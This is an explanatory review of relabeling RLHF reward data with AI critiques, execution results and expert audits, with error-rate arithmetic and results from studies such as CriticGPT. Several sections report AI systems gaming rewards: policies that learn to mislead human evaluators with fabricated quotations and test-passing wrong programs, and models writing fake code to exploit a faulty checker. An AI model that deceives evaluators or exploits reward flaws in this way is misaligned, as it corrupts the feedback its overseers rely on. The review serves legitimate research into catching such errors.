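# Relabeling with AI critiques, execution results and expert review to catch subtle errors in reward data

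## Why can fresh labels repeat the mistakes of the old ones?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgments of its answers. These people are called labelers, and their judgments are called labels. Developers use RLHF where people can recognise a good answer but cannot easily write down a rule for one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. First, labelers rank alternative answers to the same prompt. Second, if several labelers have ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings. Third, the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the rankings so that it can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the policy until it produces answers that score higher.

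The reward model usually learns from pairs. A labeler sees answers A and B and picks the better one, and training fits the scores R to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that labelers will choose answer A about 73% of the time when A scores one point higher. It has no term for correctness, so if labelers regularly prefer a wrong answer because its flaw is hard to see, the reward model that best fits their labels scores the wrong answer higher.

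### Why developers refresh the reward

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from, and training the policy changes its answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers usually judges those well but is inaccurate on the trained policy's answers. The policy can then get high scores for answers that people would not like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as overoptimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that, as optimisation continues, the learned reward can keep climbing while real preference levels off and then declines.

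Developers commonly respond with a reward refresh, in which they pause, collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Meta, where the team took the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 model versions. After each version, the team collected conversations with it, had annotators compare alternative replies, retrained the reward models and used those to train the next version. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, which is largely a matter of taste, so the case has little bearing on labels that can be plainly wrong.

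Fresh labels can improve coverage, by including kinds of answers the reward model has not been trained on, and accuracy, by being right more often than the old labels. Almost any refresh improves coverage because the answers are new, but accuracy improves only if the judging does. Suppose a policy starts writing long programs full of special cases, which nobody has labeled before. New labels will train the reward model on how people judge such programs, but a labeler who doesn't try an empty list can still miss that a program crashes on one.

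Coverage matters a good deal even by itself. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the RLHF loop four times under controlled conditions. In each round, the current policy, a small model with 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions twice, a labeler chose between the two answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. After four rounds, its true score stayed positive at the same distance. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the true ones from round to round.

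However, the gains shrank, and for most variants they were slight after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers changed. The simplest method worked best, which was to keep the labels from every round and restart the policy each time from its original checkpoint. Policies carried over from the previous round often could not recover from early overoptimisation.

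In these experiments, Wolf and colleagues took their labels from another reward model instead of a person. It had 7 billion parameters, far more than the models being trained, and they treated its labels as correct. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of coverage, but it leaves labeler error untested. The same large model also scored the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of its quirks would have been rated as better. The results therefore show how much refreshing helps when the labels are right.

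Even correct labels do not guarantee a good outcome. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy that shapes its reward model's next training set can reinforce the errors it exploits. In their simulation, a small neural network served as the reward model and learned from exact values of the true utility, yet the policy approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. The simulation retrained on a sliding window of 50 recent samples, whereas the best recipe of Wolf and colleagues kept all its data, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. In both cases the errors came from the reward model, not the labels. Human labelers add a source of error that neither experiment includes.

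### Random and systematic error

Labelers make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several of them and take the majority. Suppose each of five labelers misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority misses it when at least three of them do, which happens with probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

So the vote cuts the miss rate from 30% to about 16%, and eleven labelers would cut it to about 8%. More labels reduce this error because it is random.

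Now suppose instead that all the labelers always catch the same 70% of flaws and never notice the other 30%, perhaps because they all test programs with small numbers only. Each labeler still misses 30% of flaws, but all five now miss the same ones, and fifty labelers would miss them too. This is systematic error, and the kind of flaw the whole group misses is its blind spot. Checking labelers one at a time against known answers would show a 30% miss rate in both cases. Agreement between labelers would be misleading, because two who share the blind spot always agree on a flawed answer, while two independent labelers agree only 58% of the time.

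The distinction matters just as much once the labels become a reward. The clearest measurements come from a related method in which a program, rather than a labeler, checks each answer. If the program approves correct answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, a correct answer receives, on average, *t* − *f* more reward than a wrong one. As long as the errors are random and this difference is positive, training should move in the right direction, only more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such work, reports that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed.

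Systematic errors can do much more damage at a modest initial rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific faults into the checker. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as with a clean checker. Wrong approvals did more harm. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. By about step 50 it was approving nearly every wrong answer, which left the models almost nothing to learn from, and their accuracy stalled. Another accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write fake code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

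The near-miss checker is the most similar of these to a labeler who overlooks subtle errors, meaning real flaws that a typical labeler misses under normal working conditions. It was wrong in one narrow, predictable way, and the model learned to exploit that during training. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's initial error rate does not predict the outcome, since a run can collapse even when wrong approvals are very rare at first. These experiments used arithmetic problems and programmed checkers, and people are less consistent than programs. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about the pattern of labelers' mistakes than about their number.

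### Higher approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration with human judges, using two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. For the questions, they trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written a few simple tests, so they imitated this by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

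People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments in error, before → after |
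|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policies were trained, which looks like a shared blind spot rather than a problem with a few gullible people. Laziness does not explain the increase, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained policies fabricated more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and the programs were good at passing the kind of tests evaluators write. One wrong program passed all four of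 an evaluator's tests, leaving the evaluator certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

In an appendix to the paper, Wen and colleagues report training on an oracle reward, given only for the correct choice or for a program that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. The evaluators were just as hurried, but the more accurate reward removed most of the pressure towards answers that merely look right.

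These numbers come with a serious caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the question-answering policy had seen only the opening of each passage during training. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the cut text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the passage at all. Because the policy often could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could improve little besides persuasiveness. For the setting with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer policy model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as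 the reward rose.

They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific and programming settings, and in the programming setting the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because hurried judges do not read everything either. That is partly fair, but a judge who skims a passage still knows more than one who has never seen it. The effect sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The human study still shows that these answers got past these evaluators. In both the repaired run and the oracle appendix, training produced more correct answers when the reward could draw on what makes an answer correct.

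Wen and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed reward and did not refresh it afterward. On the task-specific questions, their evaluators approved 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 41% before training. If the same evaluators had supplied fresh labels, about two in three labels on those wrong answers would have been false. Majority voting would not have helped, because it improves on individual judgment only when individuals are right more often than not. If each of five evaluators independently had a 65% chance of approving each wrong answer, a majority would approve about 77% of them.

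Selection alone can make fresh labels repeat old mistakes, even if the policy learns no new tricks. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 70 have flaws that labelers see and 30 have flaws that they miss. Training against their labels removes 60 of the 70 visible errors and none of the hidden ones. The policy now gives 40 wrong answers instead of 100, but labelers miss 30 of those 40, so their miss rate has risen from 30% to 75% even though their skill hasn't changed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about AI-generated research, where optimisation pressure leaves mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

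When the same people label the policy's latest answers in the same way as before, the new labels bring the reward model up to date on those answers but miss the same kinds of errors. Relabeling, which means judging an answer again to confirm or replace its earlier label, has the same limit if the answer is judged the same way both times. To try to catch the errors that the last round missed, developers can change who does the judging or what labelers see, for example by adding a critique written by another model or the results of running the code.

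## How is an assisted relabeling round run, and how is its gain counted?

An assisted relabeling round starts like any reward refresh, by labeling a sample of the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues sampled only from the latest policy because answers from earlier policies would largely repeat data they already had. Labeling every answer twice would usually cost too much, so the developers choose some to relabel, using one of the methods compared below.

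For each chosen answer, the people running the round gather material that the first labeler did not have, such as a critique from another language model (the critic), a source document or the output of running the code.

The labeler then judges the answer again, ideally in two stages. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical experts assessed a section of a chatbot's answer to a medical question unaided, read comments from earlier annotators and an AI judge, and then revised their assessment. The experts reported an error in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in a further 20% afterward. In most of that 20% they had first answered that they needed to do more research, but in 8% of all cases they had first seen no error. Recording both stages lets developers count how often a comment changed a labeler's mind, but not how often the change was wrong. Cecil and Freedman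 warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway an expert.

The developers then need a rule for when the new judgment replaces the old label. If it always does, mistaken critiques change labels as easily as correct ones. It is safer to investigate conflicts before changing the label. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes such a rule in an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark. When a blind reviewer contradicted an earlier label, the researchers checked the source code and its history, and ran the program if necessary, before deciding. If an answer stays unclear, the developers can escalate it to someone with more expertise or time, or leave it out. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reserves experts for the test set. In the training set, it either removes examples whose labels a group of language models confidently contradicted or reverses those labels. This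 is cheaper than expert review, but automatic reversal can also introduce the models' systematic errors into the labels.

Finally, the developers retrain the reward model and resume training the policy. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, but each retraining then takes more compute than the last. With human labels, old labels that approved a flaw also stay in the data and contradict the new corrections, so it can be worth relabeling older answers of the same kind.

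One round is unlikely to be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers started with about 30,000 pairs and added about 15,000 more, built from the policy's own answers to target known exploits. The policy still learned to exploit the retrained reward model, and most of the exploits were new. Its reward kept rising while its score on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

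### Choosing which answers to judge again

Disagreement between labelers is the cheapest signal, because it needs only labels that the developers already have. If each of *k* labelers catches a flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others, they disagree about the answer with probability

1 − *q*ᵏ − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

For five labelers who each catch a flaw 70% of the time, the probability of disagreement is 83%, so most random misses are revealed. If no one in the group can see the flaw, *q* is zero and so is the probability of disagreement. Asking one person repeatedly has the same limit. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) calculates that an annotator with a 10% noise rate will almost never get a third label wrong, but the calculation assumes independent errors, which the paper calls a first approximation.

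Annotators can agree and still miss many errors, as Cecil and Freedman's data show. Their first annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, disagreed on 402 of 1,741 sections. They agreed that there was an error in only six of the other 1,339. GPT-5, prompted to look for factual errors, flagged 389 of the sections on which they had agreed. The researchers sent the disputed sections, the flagged sections and 43 others to medical experts, who found errors in 692 of the 834. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct if the researchers had trusted the annotators' agreement, but 90% were correct when measured against labels that included the experts' decisions. Against the same labels, an individual annotator caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 caught 71%.

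These figures somewhat overstate the AI judge's performance, because its flags helped determine which sections the experts saw. Fresh runs of the same model caught about 67%. More importantly, nobody adjudicated a random sample of the sections that both the annotators and the judge had passed, so an error that everyone missed would usually count as correct text. There are probably some errors of this kind. The pool included 35 sections where the researchers' prompt should have introduced an error but neither the annotators nor the judge had reported one.

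Panels of AI judges also share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break the link.

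Another option is to relabel pairs of answers on which the reward model has low confidence. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, which grows with a pair's distance from the training data. They sent the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick out small differences in content despite differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 27% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 76.6%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 73.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators.

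This method mainly improves coverage, because it picks out answers unlike those in the old training data. It is less suited to blind spots, because if labelers have approved the same hidden flaw hundreds of times, the reward model has seen plenty of examples and can be confidently wrong. Results on the hardest part of RM-Bench hint at this. The reward model scored 44.9%, worse than guessing, and the same routing raised the score only to 56.9%, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% when it judged every pair. Many of the errors must have been on pairs that the reward model was confident about.

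Experiments on choosing training data have been less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting pairs of the current policy's answers for labeling had no consistent advantage over picking them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long with selection. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI judges as labelers. However, the method first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then the pairs with the *largest* estimated difference in reward, so it did not test the relabeling of close calls. Skywork's developers targeted errors more directly by retrieving items similar to those their reward model had got wrong.

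Developers can use a critic to search answers directly for flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The gap reflects both the critic's selection of answers and the influence of its critiques on the reviewers. Starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented problems.

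A strict filter wastes less of the labelers' time but misses more errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice, and according to the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. For 1,892 images, the predictions of all 66 image classifiers in Guo's main set differed from the label. Of those labels, 61% were wrong, which accounts for only about a fifth of all the errors. A single classifier's predictions differed from the labels for a quarter of the images. Only 28% of those labels were wrong, but they included roughly 60% of all the errors.

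All these methods leave approved answers that nobody rechecks, and only a random audit can show how many of them contain errors. Random audits are an inefficient way to find those errors, since twenty audits yield about one correction if 5% of approved answers are flawed. Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty. The CyberGym reviewers found no mistakes in 40 sampled tasks that the audit had passed as consistent, but the paper does not treat this as proof that there are none. Even with a perfect reviewer, zero errors in 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 7%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to get more from a limited number of audits by using a model's predictions to guide which labels experts check, while keeping the statistical bounds valid. In most rounds, it is reasonable to spend most of the effort on flagged answers and always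 keep a share for random ones.

### Counting wrong labels before and after

Suppose labelers have approved *N* answers, of which a share *p* is flawed. A critic flags a share *r* of the flawed answers, which is its recall, and a share *f* of the sound ones, which are false flags. Labelers accept a true flag with probability *a* and a false flag with probability *b*, and each time they accept one they withdraw their approval. The number of wrong labels afterward is

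*N*·*p*·(1 − *r*·*a*) + *N*·(1 − *p*)·*f*·*b*.

The first term counts flawed answers that stay approved, and the second counts sound answers that lose approval. Suppose there are 1,000 approved answers, with *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.6, *f* = 0.15, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, all invented for illustration. Before the round, 200 labels are wrong. The critic raises 120 true flags and 120 false ones, and labelers accept 96 of the true flags and 24 of the false ones. That leaves 104 old errors and adds 24 new ones, so 128 labels are wrong after the round. If the critic's recall is only 0.15, labelers correct 24 labels and introduce 24 new errors, so 200 labels are still wrong.

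False flags are a practical concern. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to judge, without running the code, whether pieces of hardware-design code met their specification. In total, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. The table shows the formula's results with the measured rates of two of these models and the other numbers unchanged.

| Critic | Recall *r* | False-flag rate *f* | Flags raised | Labels changed | Wrong labels afterward |
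|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.60 | 0.15 | 240 | 120 | 128 |
| Same, with low recall | 0.15 | 0.15 | 150 | 48 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 207 | 157 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.982 | 0.588 | 667 | 251 | 137 |

GPT-4.1 caught slightly more bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it would leave almost three times as many wrong labels and take far more of the labelers' time. This estimate assumes that labelers accept both models' false flags equally often. In practice, they might grow wary of a critic that flags everything and ignore its true flags as well.

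The number of changed labels is a poor measure of success. In the low-recall row, labelers accept 32% of the flags, but the labels don't improve. The 24% that McAleese and colleagues report therefore can't by itself show how much the labels improved. The gain also depends on how many of the approved answers were flawed before the round. At the invented example's rates, the round breaks even when about 6% of them are flawed, and below that it adds more errors than it removes. A critic that helped in the first round can therefore make the labels worse in a later one, after the policy has improved, even if the critic's rates haven't changed.

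The tally counts all errors equally, though some may do more harm than others. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, wrongly approved answers did much more damage than wrongly rejected ones, which is a reason to tolerate some false flags. But false flags that follow a pattern will teach the reward model that pattern. For example, if a critic always objects to one harmless coding style, the reward model will learn to penalise that style. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may replace some human biases with new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF work worse.

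### Measuring the rates

Developers can't measure any of these rates from ordinary labels alone, but they can mix in controls, which are answers whose correctness they have already established, and hide from labelers which ones they are. They can then estimate *r* and *a* from the flawed controls, and *f* and *b* from the sound ones. They need both kinds because a critic that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every sound answer. Mahmud used matched pairs for this reason, with a correct and a buggy version of each design.

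A flag should count towards *r* only if it identifies a real flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of Mahmud's buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. A labeler who checks the stated reason might well reject the other flags. The controls also need checking. Six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

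Flawed controls are often planted, as when OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had created by changing a single operator, plausibly because a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. *BugPilot* (2025) likewise found that bugs an AI agent inserted on purpose were simpler and less varied than real ones. Bugs the agent introduced by accident while adding a feature were harder. By contrast, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones, though a bug can look natural and still be easier to find.

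The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI's planted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in its comparison set, but a labeler had already caught those natural bugs once. The natural flaws that matter most in relabeling are the ones nobody has caught, and a random audit is the way to sample them. In the invented example, the critic leaves 760 answers unflagged, 80 of them flawed. Suppose an expert audits 76 of these at random and finds 8 flawed answers. That suggests 80 flawed answers among all 760. The critic flagged another 120 flawed answers, so its estimated recall is 120 out of 200, or 0.6. But the audit is so small that the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.75.

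The auditor will miss some flaws too, and Guo's study shows how to correct for that. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an AI model had failed to classify, and about half of them come from sources that nobody had relabeled. One volunteer checked 200 of these without seeing any model's output, could decide on 143, and judged 41% of those labels wrong. The volunteer's queue also had 30 control images mixed in, on which both ImageNet relabelings agreed. The volunteer decided on 29 of them, passing 4 of 14 wrong labels as correct and marking no correct label as wrong.

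If *m* is the share of wrong labels that an annotator misses and *w* the share of correct labels that the annotator calls wrong, then a true error rate *p* will show up as an observed rate of

*p*·(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)·*w*.

Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (observed rate − *w*) / (1 − *m* − *w*).

With *m* = 4/14 and *w* = 0, the observed 41% becomes 57%. This correction is based on four mistakes; three would have given 52% and five 64%. Guo's 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%. The volunteer also marked 57 of the 200 images as unclear, which the calculation leaves out. The volunteer unknowingly labeled twelve images twice and gave the same answer both times, so checking consistency alone would not have revealed any mistakes.

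Such a correction is valid only for the kind of item on which the rates were measured. Guo also used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. The judges caught 40% to 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the set of ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, a benchmark of natural photographs that had fooled an earlier classifier, they caught 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found. Correcting their count with the rates from ImageNet gave an error rate of 0–3%, whereas the rate based on the volunteer's own labels was 10%.

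Measuring the rates on a random sample of the items in question is safer. *SALUS* (2026) does this for an AI system that looks for mistakes in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. The researchers labeled 200 random tasks from each version of a benchmark by hand, measured how often the system was right on them, and used the result to correct its overall flag rate. They estimate that 37% of the tasks in a November 2025 update of the BIRD benchmark contain an error, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. This interval is much narrower than Guo's, though it still depends on the hand labels being right.

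Developers can use a corrected rate to estimate how many labels are wrong, but not to find them, so the reward model still trains on the errors. The rate also goes out of date as training removes the flaws that labelers can see, so controls from an earlier round will probably overstate how well the critic and the labelers perform on the current one.

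## How many more errors do labelers find with AI-written critiques?

OpenAI ran the two experiments that started this line of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labelers AI-written critiques of summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) gave labelers CriticGPT's critiques of code. Both critics were much weaker than current models, since the first predates ChatGPT and CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family. Their catch rates are out of date, but how labelers used the critiques is still informative.

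### Critiques of summaries

In the 2022 experiment, labelers saw a passage, a request such as "summarize the story's setting", and an answer up to a paragraph long. They were asked to write as many criticisms of the answer as possible, reading only as much of the passage as necessary. Some labelers worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

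The answers included summaries by the model that wrote the critiques, honest summaries by a labeler, and misleading summaries in which the same labeler had hidden a flaw. That labeler later checked whether other people had found the flaw and whether their criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Working alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries that drew any criticism | 54% | 78% |
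| Average rating of those summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row is the best evidence, because nobody disputes that the hidden flaw is there. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly range from 4 to 32 points. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), also reports that assisted labelers found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. That figure counts every criticism a labeler made, whether or not it was valid.

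Because the validity rate stayed nearly constant, the critiques led labelers to make more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones. A 71% validity rate and 0.96 valid criticisms per summary imply about 0.39 invalid ones per summary, compared with about 0.23 when labelers worked alone. That is roughly one more invalid criticism for every two additional valid ones.

Most of the added criticisms were minor, and most were about something the summary left out. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies, but those increases were smaller. Apart from writing up the extra criticisms, they took about as long as they did without critiques. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per answer without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, so the second four helped slightly less than the first four.

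The design favored errors that labelers could have found themselves. Saunders and colleagues trained the critic to imitate criticisms written by the same pool of labelers, and they note that it was unlikely to produce one that no labeler would have written. A labeler had also invented each hidden flaw. The critiques could therefore help a hurried labeler catch something a colleague would have noticed, which reduces random error, but the experiment provides little evidence about errors that labelers as a group tend to miss. The task was also easy, taking people around ten minutes at most, and critiques might help more on tasks that are harder to judge.

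### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with RLHF instead of imitation. This lets a critic learn to make points that labelers would not have made themselves, as long as the labelers can recognise a good critique.

To make good critiques easier to recognise, the researchers had contractors plant bugs. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code and was supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which led to subtler bugs. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. For each critique, the contractor also rated whether it

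- caught the planted bug,
- missed any clear and severe problem,
- contained a false flag, or
- contained a nitpick, meaning a complaint too trivial to be worth making.

The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings, then used it to train the critic. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

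The final version also searches at the time of use. It generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ gives a longer critique.

The contractors used for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each answer, and could run the code and look up documentation. CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model still caught substantially more planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. If nobody in the labeler pool knows a library, adding more labelers from that pool won't help catch bugs that depend on it, but a critic that knows the library can.

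Contractors in the assisted condition started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing false claims. Their critiques contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors.

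OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. That figure is roughly how often another contractor preferred an assisted critique to an unassisted one, not the share of errors caught. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. The preference reflects completeness, accuracy and style together.

Without the search step, CriticGPT also learned from the planted bugs to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. Adding the search made them more complete.

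### False flags and nitpicks

A labeler has to work out which of a critique's comments matter. In one published sample, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't mention writing, and that its error messages might reveal sensitive information, but neither of these matters much.

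McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false flags and nitpicks. Changing λ moves the critic along this trade-off, from an average of two criticised passages per answer to five. At every setting, human–critic teams made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone for the same completeness. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF data collection for each one, which they considered too expensive. Their measurements of spurious claims are also less certain than those of planted bugs, since contractors agreed less about whether a critique contained a nitpick or a false flag than about whether it caught a specified bug.

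The right setting depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give the expected value of a comment as

*p*·*S* − *V* − (1 − *p*)·*F*,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

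*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that correcting a wrong label is worth 60 minutes of a labeler's time, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes of damage on average. Then a comment is worth showing if it has at least a 38% chance of being right. If labelers rejected every false alarm, *F* would be zero and the threshold would fall to 17%. Labelers who are good at rejecting false alarms can therefore benefit from a much less reliable critic.

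OpenAI's code reviewer makes fewer but more reliable comments when engineers will read them, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. OpenAI accepts more false alarms from automatic checks during training. A critic used for relabeling is closer to the engineers' tool, since a person has to read each comment. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only roughly the share of correct comments, because an engineer can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one.

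OpenAI acknowledges in its CriticGPT announcement that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after seeing a critique that flags a nonexistent error, but it doesn't give a rate. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured one in machine translation. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, they asked professional translators to revise existing error marks on translated texts without telling them who or what had made the marks. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added false marks on words that none of three earlier annotators had marked as errors. Translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The median translator left 9% and 14% unchanged, respectively, but one left 79%.

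These rates are similar to the 20% chance of accepting a false flag in the previous section's invented example. Labelers may accept false flags from a critic more often, because those come with a plausible argument, while the researchers placed their false marks at random and gave no reasons for them.

### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues' test on "flawless" ChatGPT answers, described in the previous section, comes closest to an actual relabeling round. Reviewers with critiques downgraded 24% of the answers the critic had flagged, while second contractors without critiques downgraded 6% of "flawless" answers. The researchers used CriticGPT without the search step, and most of the answers weren't code, which made them unlike the critic's training examples.

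The critic had also selected the answers, so the critiques alone may not have made labelers four times as good at finding errors. Separating the effects of selection and critique would require four groups.

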